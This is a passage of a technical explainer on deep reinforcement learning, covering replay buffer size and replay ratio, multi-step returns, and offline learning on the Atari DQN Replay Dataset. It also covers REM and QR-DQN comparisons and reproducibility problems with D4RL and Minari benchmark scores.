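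The exception is in the last column, where cutting the age of the oldest policy from 2.5 million to 250,000 updates lowered the median gain from 28.7 to 18.3 per cent, although the agent played ten times as much. Most games improved, but scores fell sharply on *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*. Rewards in these games are rare, and agents that learned only from recent policies seemed unable to find them. One possible reason is that a small buffer loses rare successes. If the corridor agent reaches the right exit once and then goes left for a long time, the buffer may delete its only record of the reward of 10 before the value has travelled back to cell 1.

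### Why Rainbow gained and DQN did not

With the same tenfold increase in capacity, plain DQN changed by +0.1 per cent at a fixed replay ratio and by −0.4 per cent at a fixed age of the oldest policy. To find out why Rainbow responded differently, Fedus and colleagues added each of its four components to DQN separately, and then removed each from Rainbow. These are the median changes on 20 games when capacity rose from one million to ten million at a fixed ratio:

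| Component | DQN with it added | Rainbow with it removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-step returns | +24.8% | −2.3% |
| Prioritized replay | +1.5% | +17.3% |
| Adam optimiser | −0.6% | +27.0% |
| C51 | −3.0% | +26.6% |

Only multi-step returns made the difference. An *n*-step target adds up the next *n* recorded rewards before it turns to the agent's own estimate:

$$G_t^{(n)} = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n-1} + \gamma^n \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+n}, a')$$

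In the corridor, a 3-step target carries the reward of 10 back to cell 1 in a single update. With the earlier step size of 0.5, the estimate for going right from cell 1 reaches 4.05 on the first pass. Right already looks better than left after that pass, whereas ordinary Q-learning needed four.

The drawback is that the target now depends on what the collector did next. Suppose an old policy stepped right from cell 1, turned back and took the near exit. The 3-step target for that first step is 0.81 × 2 = 1.62, even if the learner has already learned that cell 2 is worth 9. Rainbow does not correct for this. Yet multi-step returns helped when the buffer was larger, where one would expect the problem to be worse because more of the data come from old policies.

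Fedus and colleagues tested two explanations for why agents with *n*-step targets gain from a larger buffer. The first is that the *n*-step target multiplies the agent's own estimate by γ to the power *n*, so errors in the estimate count for less. But when they gave one-step DQN the same smaller multiplier, it still gained nothing from a larger buffer. The second is that a sum of several rewards varies more from one recording to the next, and a larger buffer could steady the learning by holding more varied data. To reduce this variance, they turned off a setting that makes the game repeat the previous action at random. The gains from a larger buffer shrank, most of all for large *n*, but did not disappear, so variance explains only part of the effect.

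Buffer size alone can therefore change which algorithm scores higher. Suppose a one-step agent scores 100 and a multi-step agent scores 90, both with a buffer of one million transitions. If a buffer of ten million changes each agent's score as it did in the median game here, they will score about 100 and 112.

### A conflicting result on large buffers

Three years earlier, Zhang and Sutton had found that large buffers can badly harm learning. They trained Q-learning agents with buffers of 100 to one million transitions on a grid maze, a simulated moon landing and the Atari game Pong, updating once on ten transitions at every step. In the maze, an agent that kept its estimates in a table learned fastest with a buffer of 100. An agent with a small neural network learned nothing with a buffer that small, did well with 10,000, and never found the best route with 100,000 or more. In the moon landing,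 1,000 was best and the two largest buffers failed again.

They attribute the harm to delay. If the agent draws one transition per step from a full buffer of *m*, the chance that it uses a new transition within the next *k* steps (for *k* up to *m*) is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)^k$$

If an agent draws one stored transition at random per step, its chance of replaying a given transition within 1,000 steps is 63 per cent with a buffer of 1,000 and 0.1 per cent with a buffer of a million. With a large buffer, an important discovery can therefore take a long time to affect the policy and the data the agent collects next. To test this, Zhang and Sutton added the newest transition to every batch. Agents with large buffers then learned much faster in a maze and did better in a moon-landing task, but improved little in Pong.

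Fedus and colleagues note that their DQN result disagrees with Zhang and Sutton's, since a larger buffer neither helped nor hurt. But the largest buffer Zhang and Sutton tested was the smallest in the DQN comparison. They also trained for fewer than a million steps, so their largest buffer never deleted anything, while the Atari runs replaced the contents of a million-transition buffer many times. The tasks, networks and replay ratios differed as well. The two findings can both be true, and neither establishes a buffer size that is safe to use everywhere.

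Zhang and Sutton's results also show how testing a single setting could mislead. In the moon-landing task, a network agent with no buffer came close to the best result, while agents with the standard buffer of a million transitions failed. Testing only the standard size there would have made replay look harmful, but in the maze, the network agent learned nothing without a buffer.

Researchers still rarely tune the replay buffer. Panahi, Ashrafi and Du (2026) report in *Endpoint Replay* that nearly every off-policy deep agent follows DQN in storing the most recent million transitions and sampling them uniformly. They compressed the buffer tenfold by keeping 10,000 recent transitions whole and summarising older experience in 90,000 ten-step transitions. Each ten-step transition starts where the previous one ended, so the learner keeps updating the states from which it bootstraps. On 12 Atari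 games with ten runs each, the compressed buffer beat the full one in six games, tied in one and did slightly worse in five. Part of its advantage came from games in which a small buffer beats a large one anyway. A buffer of the same size that kept a uniform sample of isolated transitions from the whole run did poorly, so the choice of what to keep can matter as much as the buffer's size.

### More reuse, or no buffer at all

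According to *R2R2* (2026), standard off-policy agents make at most one update per transition to avoid overfitting, but recent ones make up to about 20. With so many updates, an agent can overfit its earliest experience, according to the survey *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025). This can do lasting damage because the agent's early policy also affects what data it collects next.

Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, treat the replay ratio σ as a way to trade computation for data. On 12 simulated control tasks, the number of transitions needed to reach a given score followed

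$$D(\sigma) \approx D_{\min} + \left(\frac{\beta}{\sigma}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where the constants depend on the task and the target score. More updates per transition reduce the data requirement towards a minimum, but cost more computation. The best batch size and learning rate both fall as the ratio rises. A smaller batch limits how often the agent uses each transition, and a lower learning rate helps the network stay able to fit new targets. On one group of tasks, Rybkin and colleagues compared this adjustment with the usual practice of tuning at a ratio of 2 and keeping those settings for all ratios. The usual practice did worse at the other ratios. An experiment that changes only the replay ratio may therefore make heavy reuse look worse than it is.

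The best ratio also depends on the game. In *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026), more reuse steadily improved scores on *BankHeist*, whereas scores on *Breakout* peaked at low ratios. The best ratio can also depend on the algorithm. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) introduced a method that trains two Q-functions and uses each to compute the other's targets. At a ratio of 1/8, it beat Double DQN, an established algorithm run at its usual 1/4, on 47 of 57 Atari games. Raising the new method's ratio to 1/4 lowered its score in a test on 11 games, so the size of its lead depends partly on the ratio. Double DQN did not benefit from running at 1/8 across all 57 games, so the lower ratio alone does not explain the lead.

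Other agents do without a large buffer. PQN, which Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, runs many copies of a game at once. The copies supply varied transitions, so the agent can learn from them immediately. Rescaling the network's internal signals keeps training stable. Adding a million-transition buffer gave the same final score but made training take about six times as long. PQN reached human-level scores on 40 of 57 Atari games and did worst mainly where rewards are hard to find. Gallici and colleagues suspect that taking random actions is too simple a way to explore those games.

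The number of copies is then another setting that affects the data. When Vandergrift and colleagues cut PQN from 128 copies of a simplified Atari game to one and changed nothing else, its performance fell. To restore the balance between updates and data, they had to run the single copy for much longer before each round of updates, and PQN lost much of its speed.

Streaming agents discard each transition after one update, which makes them notoriously inefficient with data, according to *Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026). In that paper, Nilaksh, Clavaud and colleagues narrowed the gap to agents with a buffer by also training the network to predict its own future internal representations, so that it learns more from each frame. *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) reports that streaming agents on robots have learned from scratch to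 do tasks such as reaching, but that walking on four legs and handling objects remain harder.

### Return while exploring and return in evaluation

Researchers must also choose how to measure the score. The online return is the reward an agent earns while it learns, so it reflects any reward the agent loses by exploring. In an evaluation rollout, the experimenter pauses learning and runs the current policy in separate episodes, usually with exploration off.

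Evaluation return and online return can differ even when the policy is perfect. An agent that has learned to go right everywhere in the corridor earns 8.1 in evaluation. Its average online return is 7.63 with a random-action rate of 0.1 and 8.05 with a rate of 0.01. The agent's learning curve would therefore rise as the rate fell, even though the agent had learned nothing new.

Vandergrift and colleagues measured both for two agents. They ran SAC (soft actor-critic), an off-policy agent that draws its actions from a probability distribution, on a simulated running robot called Half-Cheetah, and the DQN agent on simplified Breakout. They averaged 30 runs for SAC and 50 for DQN. For both agents the evaluation curve was smoother and higher, though they describe the gap as "not that big". A small gap is unsurprising for DQN, which took only one random action in a hundred for most of the run.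 They expect a much larger gap where one exploratory action can ruin an episode.

They argue that the right measure depends on the purpose. If an agent learns while it runs a water treatment plant, its exploratory mistakes have real consequences, so the online return is the better measure. If the aim is to find a good policy for a simulator, evaluation rollouts are better, and the experimenter can keep the best policy found along the way. In one of their experiments, PPO's online return collapsed late in a run of 50 million steps, but a policy saved earlier kept its high score, so whether the run succeeded depends on the measure.

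In evaluation rollouts, exploration no longer lowers the score directly, but it still affects the score through the training data. The narrow agent, for example, scores only 2 in evaluation.

### What a fixed dataset removes

When several learners train on the same fixed dataset, none of them has its own random-action rate, exploration bonus or eviction rule. The experimenter must still choose the sampling rule, batch size, number of updates and length of the multi-step targets, but these choices no longer affect what data is collected.

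Fedus and colleagues tested multi-step returns again in this setting by training offline versions of DQN and C51 on all the data that an online DQN agent had recorded over 200 million frames of each game. Both learners did better with *n* greater than 1, and *n* = 3 worked well. Better exploration cannot explain the gain, because the data were the same for every *n*. The data also came from policies that the learner could not update or correct, which is where uncorrected multi-step targets have the least theoretical support.

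A dataset reflects the choices of the agent that collected it. Suppose an agent that already prefers to go right records 1,000 episodes in the corridor. With a random-action rate of 0.01, it goes left on the first step in about five episodes, and with a rate of 0.1, in about fifty. Every learner gets the same examples, but some learn better than others from only five. The ranking of offline learners can therefore still depend on how much the collector explored.

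## The fixed-dataset test on Atari games

In *Striving for Simplicity in Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2019) recorded everything that DQN agents did while learning to play Atari games, then trained other agents on the recordings. They wanted to compare how well algorithms learn from the same experience, apart from how well they explore. They also wanted simpler algorithms and experiments that others could reproduce more easily. The study appeared at a conference in 2020 under the title *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

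The optimism was a response to earlier reports that standard off-policy agents diverge or learn poorly from fixed data. If that had been true on Atari, the test would have been little use for ranking algorithms, because they would all have failed.

### The DQN Replay Dataset

Agarwal and colleagues trained DQN on 60 Atari games for 200 million frames each. They ran each game five times with different random starting weights and saved every transition, which gave 300 datasets of about 50 million transitions each, or 15 billion in total. A single game's dataset is about 3.5 times as large as ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

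The games had "sticky actions", meaning that at each step the game had a 25 per cent chance of repeating the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. This makes the games harder because the same choice on the same screen can have different results, so an agent can't succeed just by memorising one sequence of button presses.

Few of the recorded actions were deliberate exploration. The probability that DQN acted at random fell to 0.01 over the first 250,000 of its 50 million steps. If it fell linearly from 1, about 620,000 actions per run were random, a little over 1 per cent. Much of the variety in the data comes from changes in DQN's policy, since each recording covers its play from the start of training to the end.

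Each offline learner trained on the recording of one DQN run, and Agarwal and colleagues tested its policy in the live game, with one action in a thousand chosen at random. For each game, they reported the learner's best evaluation score during training, averaged over five runs, so they also used live play to select which version of the policy to report.

Atari games award points on very different scales, so the study converts each result to a normalised score:

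$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{min}}{\text{max} - \text{min}}$$

Here min and max are the lower and higher of two reference scores, those of random play and the fully trained online DQN. If random play earns 100 points and online DQN earns 1,100, an agent with 1,300 points has a normalised score of 120 per cent. On *Skiing* and *Solaris*, DQN did worse than random play, so 100 per cent is the random-play score. In the other games, it is the score of the best policy that online DQN reached. To match that policy, an offline learner has to do better than imitate the average play in its data, which includes all of DQN's early mistakes.

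The main result for each learner is its median over the 60 games, which limits the effect of a huge lead in one game or a collapse in a few.

### The learners

All the learners were forms of Q-learning. Agarwal and colleagues left out prioritized replay and multi-step returns to keep the comparison simple.

The published version of DQN uses an optimiser called RMSProp to turn gradients into changes to the network's weights. RMSProp takes smaller steps for weights whose gradients have recently been large. Adam, a newer optimiser, also does this, and it averages the gradients over recent batches to steady the direction of each step. The study included a second version of DQN that used Adam with the settings published for QR-DQN.

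QR-DQN estimates the distribution of possible returns as well as their average. It has 200 outputs for each action, and each estimates a different quantile of the return, from lowest to highest. If an action led to a return of 2 half the time and 8.1 the other half, about a hundred outputs would settle near each value. The agent chooses actions by the average of the outputs, which is 5.05 in this example. QR-DQN also uses the Adam optimizer, so it differs from the published DQN in several ways.

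Ensemble-DQN also has 200 outputs per action, but each is an ordinary Q-value. The outputs come from separate final layers, called heads, on top of a shared network. The heads start with different random weights and learn from the same batches, each with its own target:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(Q_\theta^k(s,a) - y_k\right)\right], \qquad y_k = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\theta'}^k(s',a')$$

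*K* is the number of heads, $y_k$ is the target for head *k*, θ′ is again the frozen copy of the weights, and ℓ is the Huber loss. This loss grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones, so a single transition with a large error can't cause an enormous update. A variant, Averaged Ensemble-DQN, trains every head towards a target based on the average of all the heads. Both agents choose actions using the average Q-value across heads.

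### Random Ensemble Mixture

Agarwal and colleagues designed Random Ensemble Mixture (REM) as a simpler alternative to QR-DQN. It has the same 200 heads as Ensemble-DQN but trains random mixtures of them. It starts from the observation that a weighted average of several estimates of a Q-value is itself an estimate of that Q-value. Each update works as follows:

1. The learner draws a batch of 32 transitions from the dataset.
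2. It draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each head and divides each number by their sum. This gives weights α₁ to α_K that add up to 1.
3. It uses these weights to average the heads' current estimates for the recorded action.
4. It averages the frozen copy's estimates for every action in the next state, with the same weights. The highest of these averages, discounted and added to the reward, is the target.
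5. It changes the network to shrink the gap between the averaged estimate and the target, then draws new weights for the next batch.

If $\bar{Q}$ stands for the weighted average of the heads and *y* for the target, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(\bar{Q}_{\theta}(s,a) - y\right)\right], \qquad \bar{Q}_{\theta}(s,a) = \sum_k \alpha_k Q_\theta^k(s,a), \qquad y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} \bar{Q}_{\theta'}(s',a')$$

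When REM plays the game, it uses the plain average of all heads.

Two heads are enough to show the difference from Ensemble-DQN. Suppose both are learning the value of stepping right from cell 1 of the corridor, with γ = 0.9 and no reward for the step:

| | Cell 1, right | Cell 2, left | Cell 2, right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Head A | 7 | 6 | 10 |
| Head B | 9 | 9 | 7 |

In Ensemble-DQN, each head learns from its own value estimates for cell 2, so head A moves towards 0.9 × 10 = 9 and head B towards 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The two heads give their highest estimates to different actions in that cell.

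Suppose REM's weights for the first batch are 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. The averaged estimate for cell 1 is 7.5. In cell 2, left averages 6.75 and right 9.25, so the target is 0.9 × 9.25 = 8.33. The update raises both heads, A three times as much as B. If the next batch reverses the weights, the averaged estimate is 8.5 and the target is 7.43, so the update lowers both heads, B more than A. If both updates are calculated from the same starting values, together they raise A and lower B, which brings the heads closer.

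Agarwal and colleagues compare this to dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that the network does not rely too much on any one part. They also prove that, under certain conditions, all the heads agree when the loss is minimized. If the network can also represent the best possible Q-values, the heads agree on those. However, these Q-values are the best for the environment as it appears in the data, so in a corridor dataset that contained only exits to the left, REM could minimize its loss without learning anything about the reward of 10.

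### Scores and the effect of the optimiser

The offline learners made either the same number of updates as online DQN or five times as many. The table gives each median score and, in brackets, the number of games out of 60 in which the learner beat the fully trained online DQN.

| Offline learner | Same number of updates | Five times as many |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DQN (RMSProp) | 74.4% (10) | 83.4% (17) |
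| DQN (Adam) | 104.6% (39) | 111.9% (41) |
| Ensemble-DQN | 92.5% (26) | 111.0% (39) |
| Averaged Ensemble-DQN | 88.6% (24) | 112.1% (43) |
| QR-DQN | 115.0% (44) | 118.9% (45) |
| REM | 103.7% (35) | 123.8% (49) |

After the longer training, every learner except the published DQN had a higher median than the agent that collected the data. None of the learners explored during training, and all learned from the same transitions, so the spread in their medians, from 83.4 to 123.8 per cent, must come from how they learned. Agarwal and colleagues interpret the gap between offline DQN and offline QR-DQN as a difference in how well they exploit offline data.

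Switching DQN's optimiser from RMSProp to Adam closes most of the gap between DQN and QR-DQN. With five times the usual updates, the switch raised DQN's median from 83.4 to 111.9 per cent, which is 28.5 of the 35.5 points between them, or about 80 per cent of the gap. With the usual number of updates, it closed about 74 per cent.

QR-DQN's main idea is to estimate a distribution of returns, and Adam is unrelated to that. Someone who compared only the two published agents on this dataset could have ruled out exploration as the cause and still credited the wrong part of the algorithm. To find which part of an algorithm caused a gain, an experimenter has to change one part at a time, even when the data is fixed. The remaining 7 points can't all be attributed to estimating a distribution either, because QR-DQN also has 200 outputs per action where DQN has one.

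REM's advantage is easier to trace. Ensemble-DQN, Averaged Ensemble-DQN and REM share the same network and optimiser and differ only in their losses. After the longer training, Ensemble-DQN scored slightly below plain DQN with Adam, so adding 200 heads did not help by itself. Averaging the targets raised Ensemble-DQN's score by about one point, while using random mixtures raised it by almost 13. This is good evidence that the mixing itself matters.

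The ranking also depends on how long the learners train. With the usual number of updates, REM was 11 points behind QR-DQN and slightly behind DQN with Adam. With five times as many, it came first. The multiple heads seem to be the reason for the slow start. At the usual number of updates, Ensemble-DQN was 12 points below DQN with Adam, and after the longer training only 1 point below. REM's lead over Ensemble-DQN was about the same in both cases, at 11 and 13 points. (These differences are approximate, because the game in the middle of the ranking may not be the same for each learner.)

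Agarwal and colleagues prefer to judge an offline algorithm by its results after the longer training. As in supervised learning, they care more about how well a learner eventually performs with a dataset than about its score after a fixed number of updates, as long as the computation is practical. An offline update took about a third as long as an online one because the learner did not have to play the game, so training for five times as many updates took only about 1.67 times as long as an online DQN run.

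In some games, the score fell after enough updates, which the study describes as overfitting. These declines don't appear in the medians because they use each run's best score.

### Smaller and weaker datasets

Agarwal and colleagues tested how many of the fifty million transitions per run the learners needed. For five games, they trained REM and QR-DQN on 1, 10, 20, 50 or 100 per cent of the data, drawing complete episodes at random from each recording. With 10 per cent or more, both agents performed about as well as online DQN on most of these games. With 1 per cent, their scores dropped drastically and the training loss sometimes diverged.

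Shrinking the dataset also meant that each transition was reused more often. All these learners made five times the usual number of updates, so they used each transition about 40 times with the full dataset, 400 times with a tenth of it and 4,000 times with a hundredth. The failure at 1 per cent could come from missing experience, overfitting the experience that remained, or both. A learner with fewer updates might have done better on the smallest dataset.

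In another experiment, the learners trained only on the first 20 million frames of each recording, made when DQN was still a much weaker player. Agarwal and colleagues report that REM and QR-DQN outperformed the best policy DQN had reached by that point. The learners had no examples of expert play and could not try anything new, so they must have made better use of DQN's early experience than DQN had. A Q-learner can do this by combining good parts of different episodes, as in the corridor example.

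The first 20 million frames contain 5 million transitions, as many as the random 10 per cent sample, but they come only from the beginning of DQN's training, while the random sample includes play from every stage. The standard of success was also lower for the early frames, since the learners had to beat the best policy of a partly trained DQN rather than match a fully trained one.

Other datasets can change the ranking or make all these learners fail. *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compared DQN, QR-DQN and REM on simplified Atari games, with five kinds of data for each game. These are the scores on simplified *Breakout*, together with those of a learner that simply copies the recorded actions:

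| Type of data | DQN | QR-DQN | REM | Copying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Mixed | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Replay | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Noisy | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Expert | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.82 |

REM had no consistent lead. On the replay data, which are the most similar to the DQN recordings, it had the lowest score of the three Q-learners, though the scores varied too much between runs to rank them. On expert data, all three learned almost nothing, while copying worked well. Copying did poorly on random data, so a test on either dataset alone would have been misleading.

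REM's first place on the DQN recordings is therefore a result about large datasets from a learning agent, with many updates.

### From the offline ranking back to online play

If an offline score measures how well an algorithm learns from data, a high score should help identify good online agents. Agarwal and colleagues tested this by letting REM collect its own data for 200 million frames per game.

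Training REM online brought back the choices that the fixed dataset had removed. Online REM stored its most recent million transitions instead of having all 50 million from the start. To explore, it drew a random mixture of its Q-values at the start of each episode and followed that mixture throughout, with occasional random actions. Different mixtures may rank different actions highest, so the agent's behaviour varies between episodes. The idea came from Bootstrapped-DQN, an agent that picks one of several Q-functions to follow in each episode.

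The learner changed too. Online REM used four separate networks instead of 200 heads on one network, because separate networks had learned faster in the offline experiments. Agarwal and colleagues also tuned one setting of the Adam optimizer for online REM on five games.

| Online agent | Median score | Games above online DQN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C51 | 119.0% | 44 |
| Bootstrapped-DQN | 122.8% | 53 |
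| REM | 134.0% | 52 |
| QR-DQN | 134.8% | 52 |

REM only equalled QR-DQN online, so its offline lead of about 5 points did not carry over. The tie also differed from the shorter offline runs, where QR-DQN was 11 points ahead. Online REM had different networks and a new exploration rule, so the comparison can't show which of these changes affected the result.

The comparison with Bootstrapped-DQN is more informative about REM's loss function. Agarwal and colleagues gave their version of that agent four separate networks and the same Adam settings as online REM, and REM's median was 11 points higher, close to its offline lead over Ensemble-DQN. Bootstrapped-DQN beat online DQN in one more game than REM did, but apparently by smaller margins.

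QR-DQN also kept its large lead over the published DQN in online play. The lead was about 36 points offline, after the longer training, and about 35 online. But the online comparison did not include DQN with Adam, so we can't tell how much of the online lead came from the optimiser.

An offline ranking may not hold online because learning speed matters more there. Agarwal and colleagues point out that an agent that learns faster also collects more relevant data, which helps it learn further. A slow learner can catch up on a fixed dataset if it gets enough updates, but online it may spend much of its run collecting data from poor play. REM with 200 heads learned slowly, and the switch to four separate networks was an attempt to fix this before the agent had to collect its own data.

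The same algorithm also scored higher when it collected its own data. With the usual number of updates, QR-DQN's median was 115.0 per cent on DQN's data and 134.8 per cent on its own. DQN's was 74.4 per cent offline and, by definition, 100 per cent online. These are differences of about 20 and 26 points, although the online agents also learned from newer transitions at each stage. Offline DQN scored lower than the agent that produced its dataset, which used the same algorithm and the same number of updates. DQN being bad at exploiting data therefore can't be the only reason for its low offline score. The score may also reflect the loss of feedback on its own mistakes, which is a separate problem from finding new rewards.

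Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the offline benchmark can help researchers design good online agents. REM supports this, since an idea they developed on fixed data led to an online agent about as good as the much more complicated QR-DQN. But REM is one case, and the exact order of the algorithms changed online. Researchers can use an offline ranking to choose which algorithms to try online, especially when the differences are large, but a lead of a few points is weak evidence of which agent will perform best once each collects its own data.

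### Later uses of the dataset

*RL Unplugged* (2020), a collection of offline benchmarks, is also designed to test how well algorithms learn from a fixed dataset, and it includes a version of the Atari recordings. Many later projects have instead used the recordings to train one large model on many games at once.

These projects often use only part of the data. *A Large Recurrent Action Model* (2024) used the last 5 million transitions from each of 41 games, 205 million in total, to train a model that also learned robotics tasks. It therefore kept the play from the end of the DQN's training and dropped the early play, the opposite of the 20-million-frame experiment. *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* (2025) used 39 games. It introduces a better way to choose the desired return for a model that takes that return as part of its input and predicts actions to match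 it.

*MHWA* (2026) reports that the original files are no longer publicly available. Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi had offered them for download on the *DQN Replay Dataset* page, along with code to generate similar data, but replacing the full dataset would take 300 new DQN runs. *MHWA* therefore used the version in *RL Unplugged*, which has the same data distribution but lacks the game *Berzerk*. It took two of the five runs for each of 14 games and sampled 10 per cent of their transitions, about 10 million per game.

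The model in *MHWA* learns to predict the next screen, the reward and Q-values. With 77 million parameters, it scored 0.884 on a scale where random play is 0 and human play is 1. An earlier design with 70 million parameters scored 0.529 after training on the same data with the same batch size. Both figures average the middle half of the scores across games and training runs. Better exploration can't explain this gap, but the two models differ in several parts, as DQN and QR-DQN did. *MHWA* therefore removed or changed parts one at a time, in a smaller version of the model on six games. Making the part that tracks slow changes read every step instead of every fourth lowered the score most, by 62 per cent.

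*Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) also built a new fixed Atari dataset, to test whether increasing model size is enough for a model to learn the dynamics of many games. The dataset does not rely on purely random play, because a random agent never reaches the later stages of games such as *Hero* and *Frostbite*.

The newer public datasets are much smaller. *Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues, 2026) describes a library of 338 datasets for robots, mazes, Atari and other tasks, with 55 million steps in total, only slightly more than one DQN run on one game in the 2019 recordings. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) uses newly collected Atari datasets with 100,000 states per game, because the library's were too small for its comparisons. The new datasets are still only a fifth the size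 of the 1 per cent samples on which REM and QR-DQN failed, though they come from trained policies rather than a whole training run.

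## What a fixed dataset makes reproducible and what it does not

Agarwal and colleagues also recommended fixed datasets because they make experiments easier to reproduce. The argument has four parts:

1. Every laboratory can train on the same file, so nobody has to collect the data again.
2. Chance affects less of the experiment. Online, a new random seed also changes the experience that the agent collects. Offline, it changes only the network's starting weights and the choice of batches.
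3. Training needs no simulator, so a laboratory can afford more runs. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, made a million updates with one offline algorithm in about three minutes on a single GPU.
4. The experimenter can fix the order of the training batches. With the same seed, every learner gets the same transitions in the same order. In an online run, the same position in the replay buffer would hold a different transition for each agent.

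With the dataset, code, seeds and software versions, a laboratory can repeat a run almost exactly. Reproducing a published score is harder, because a second team often writes its own code or tests the policy in a newer simulator. A claim that one algorithm learns better than another should also hold on new data, and checking that requires more than one dataset.

### Seeds, code and settings

Scores can vary widely between runs on the same dataset. *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto and Gu, 2021) introduced TD3+BC, which modifies TD3, an online actor-critic algorithm, to penalize actions that differ from the recorded ones. The paper tested it on D4RL, the most widely used collection of offline datasets, where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100. On one dataset for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, TD3+BC averaged 112.2 over five seeds, with a standard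 deviation of 0.2. Fisher-BRC, a more complicated algorithm, averaged 90.6 with a standard deviation of 43.3. A laboratory that ran Fisher-BRC once could have concluded either that it works well or that it fails.

Scores also depend on small implementation details. Fujimoto and Gu examined the changes that Fisher-BRC and CQL (conservative Q-learning, which lowers the value estimates of actions outside the data) make to their shared online algorithm, apart from their main ideas. CQL first trains its policy to imitate the data, and in evaluation it samples several actions and takes the one with the highest value. Fisher-BRC adds a constant bonus to every reward. When Fujimoto and Gu removed these and similar changes, scores fell sharply on many tasks. Neither algorithm's paper mentions separate validation data, so Fujimoto and Gu assume the changes were chosen with the test datasets in mind.

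CQL has been especially hard to reproduce. On expert data for Hopper, Fujimoto and Gu got a score of 111.2 with the original authors' code, while Jackson and colleagues got 1.4 with their own reimplementation. The spread over five seeds was at most about 2 points in each case, so more seeds would not have revealed the problem. The two teams may also have used different settings.

Scores usually vary more across hyperparameter settings, such as the learning rate or network size, than across seeds. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* found this in 92 per cent of 731 pairs of an algorithm and a dataset, or 83 per cent without outliers. Among the best quarter of settings, the two kinds of variation were about equal. Running an untuned baseline with ten seeds may therefore give a precise estimate of how well a bad setting works.

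### Dataset versions and score scales

Datasets with the same name can also differ. Fujimoto and Gu ran TD3+BC with the same settings on two versions of D4RL. Jackson and colleagues later rewrote the algorithm. The table gives average scores over five seeds, with standard deviations. A partly trained policy collected the "medium" data, and "medium-replay" contains the experience such a policy learned from.

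| Dataset | Fujimoto and Gu, version 0 | Fujimoto and Gu, version 2 | Jackson and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 42.8 ± 0.3 | 48.3 ± 0.3 | 48.6 ± 0.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 99.5 ± 1.0 | 59.3 ± 4.2 | 62.3 ± 4.9 |
| Walker2d, medium | 79.7 ± 1.8 | 83.7 ± 2.1 | 84.5 ± 0.7 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 43.3 ± 0.5 | 44.6 ± 0.5 | 44.8 ± 0.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 31.4 ± 3.0 | 60.9 ± 18.8 | 51.1 ± 24.0 |
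| Walker2d, medium-replay | 25.2 ± 5.1 | 81.8 ± 5.5 | 78.4 ± 4.0 |

The rewritten code gave scores close to those for version 2, so others can reproduce this algorithm's results. Changing the version had a much larger effect, lowering one score by 40 points and raising another by 57. These changes mostly cancelled out across all 15 datasets, and the total score rose by only about 3 per cent. *JumpStart* reports that papers still sometimes copy baseline scores from one version into a table for another.

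D4RL depends on simulator software that nobody maintains any more, so Younis and colleagues regenerated its tasks with current software for the Minari library. The new data are not identical to the old, but each dataset comes with the seeds, software versions and environment settings needed to rebuild it. These details matter for evaluation as well as training, because a different time limit or simulator version can change a policy's score, and the transitions alone would not reveal the mismatch. The records are not always complete. For the Atari datasets, *JumpStart* had to recover some image-processing steps from the scripts that generated the data.

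Some scores stayed nearly the same on the new data. On the simplest maze for a four-legged robot, IQL (implicit Q-learning, which never evaluates actions outside the data) scored 87.7, against 87.5 in earlier published results. In the larger mazes, however, a learner that copies the recorded actions scored higher on the new data than on the original data.

The scoring scale can also change. Minari also has new datasets for the walking robots, and the expert that defines a score of 100 for Walker2d gets 1.49 times the return of D4RL's expert. A policy that scored 100 on the old scale would score about 67 on the new one. *JumpStart* uses a third scale, on which 1 is the dataset's average return. On Minari's weakest Hopper data, copying scores 83.4 out of 100 in the tests of Younis and colleagues and 1.94 in *JumpStart*, so the same kind of learner seems to fall short of the target in one study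 and nearly double it in the other.

Even the comparison between two algorithms can change from one study to another. On Minari's six mazes for the four-legged robot, Younis and colleagues found copying and IQL almost tied, with averages of 47.0 and 48.6. In *JumpStart*, IQL was far ahead, at 0.57 to copying's 0.22 (averages of the middle half of the scores). The studies used different code and tuning, and Younis and colleagues reported the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy from some point in training), while *JumpStart* reported the last.

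### Unstable policies and the choice of checkpoint

The choice of checkpoint matters because offline policies can be unstable at the end of training. Fujimoto and Gu trained each learner for a million updates and tested it for ten episodes after every 5,000 updates. In the final test, the worst episode often scored far below the average. The average also changed between tests, so stopping a little earlier or later could give a very different score. Neither problem was nearly as severe in policies trained with online TD3.

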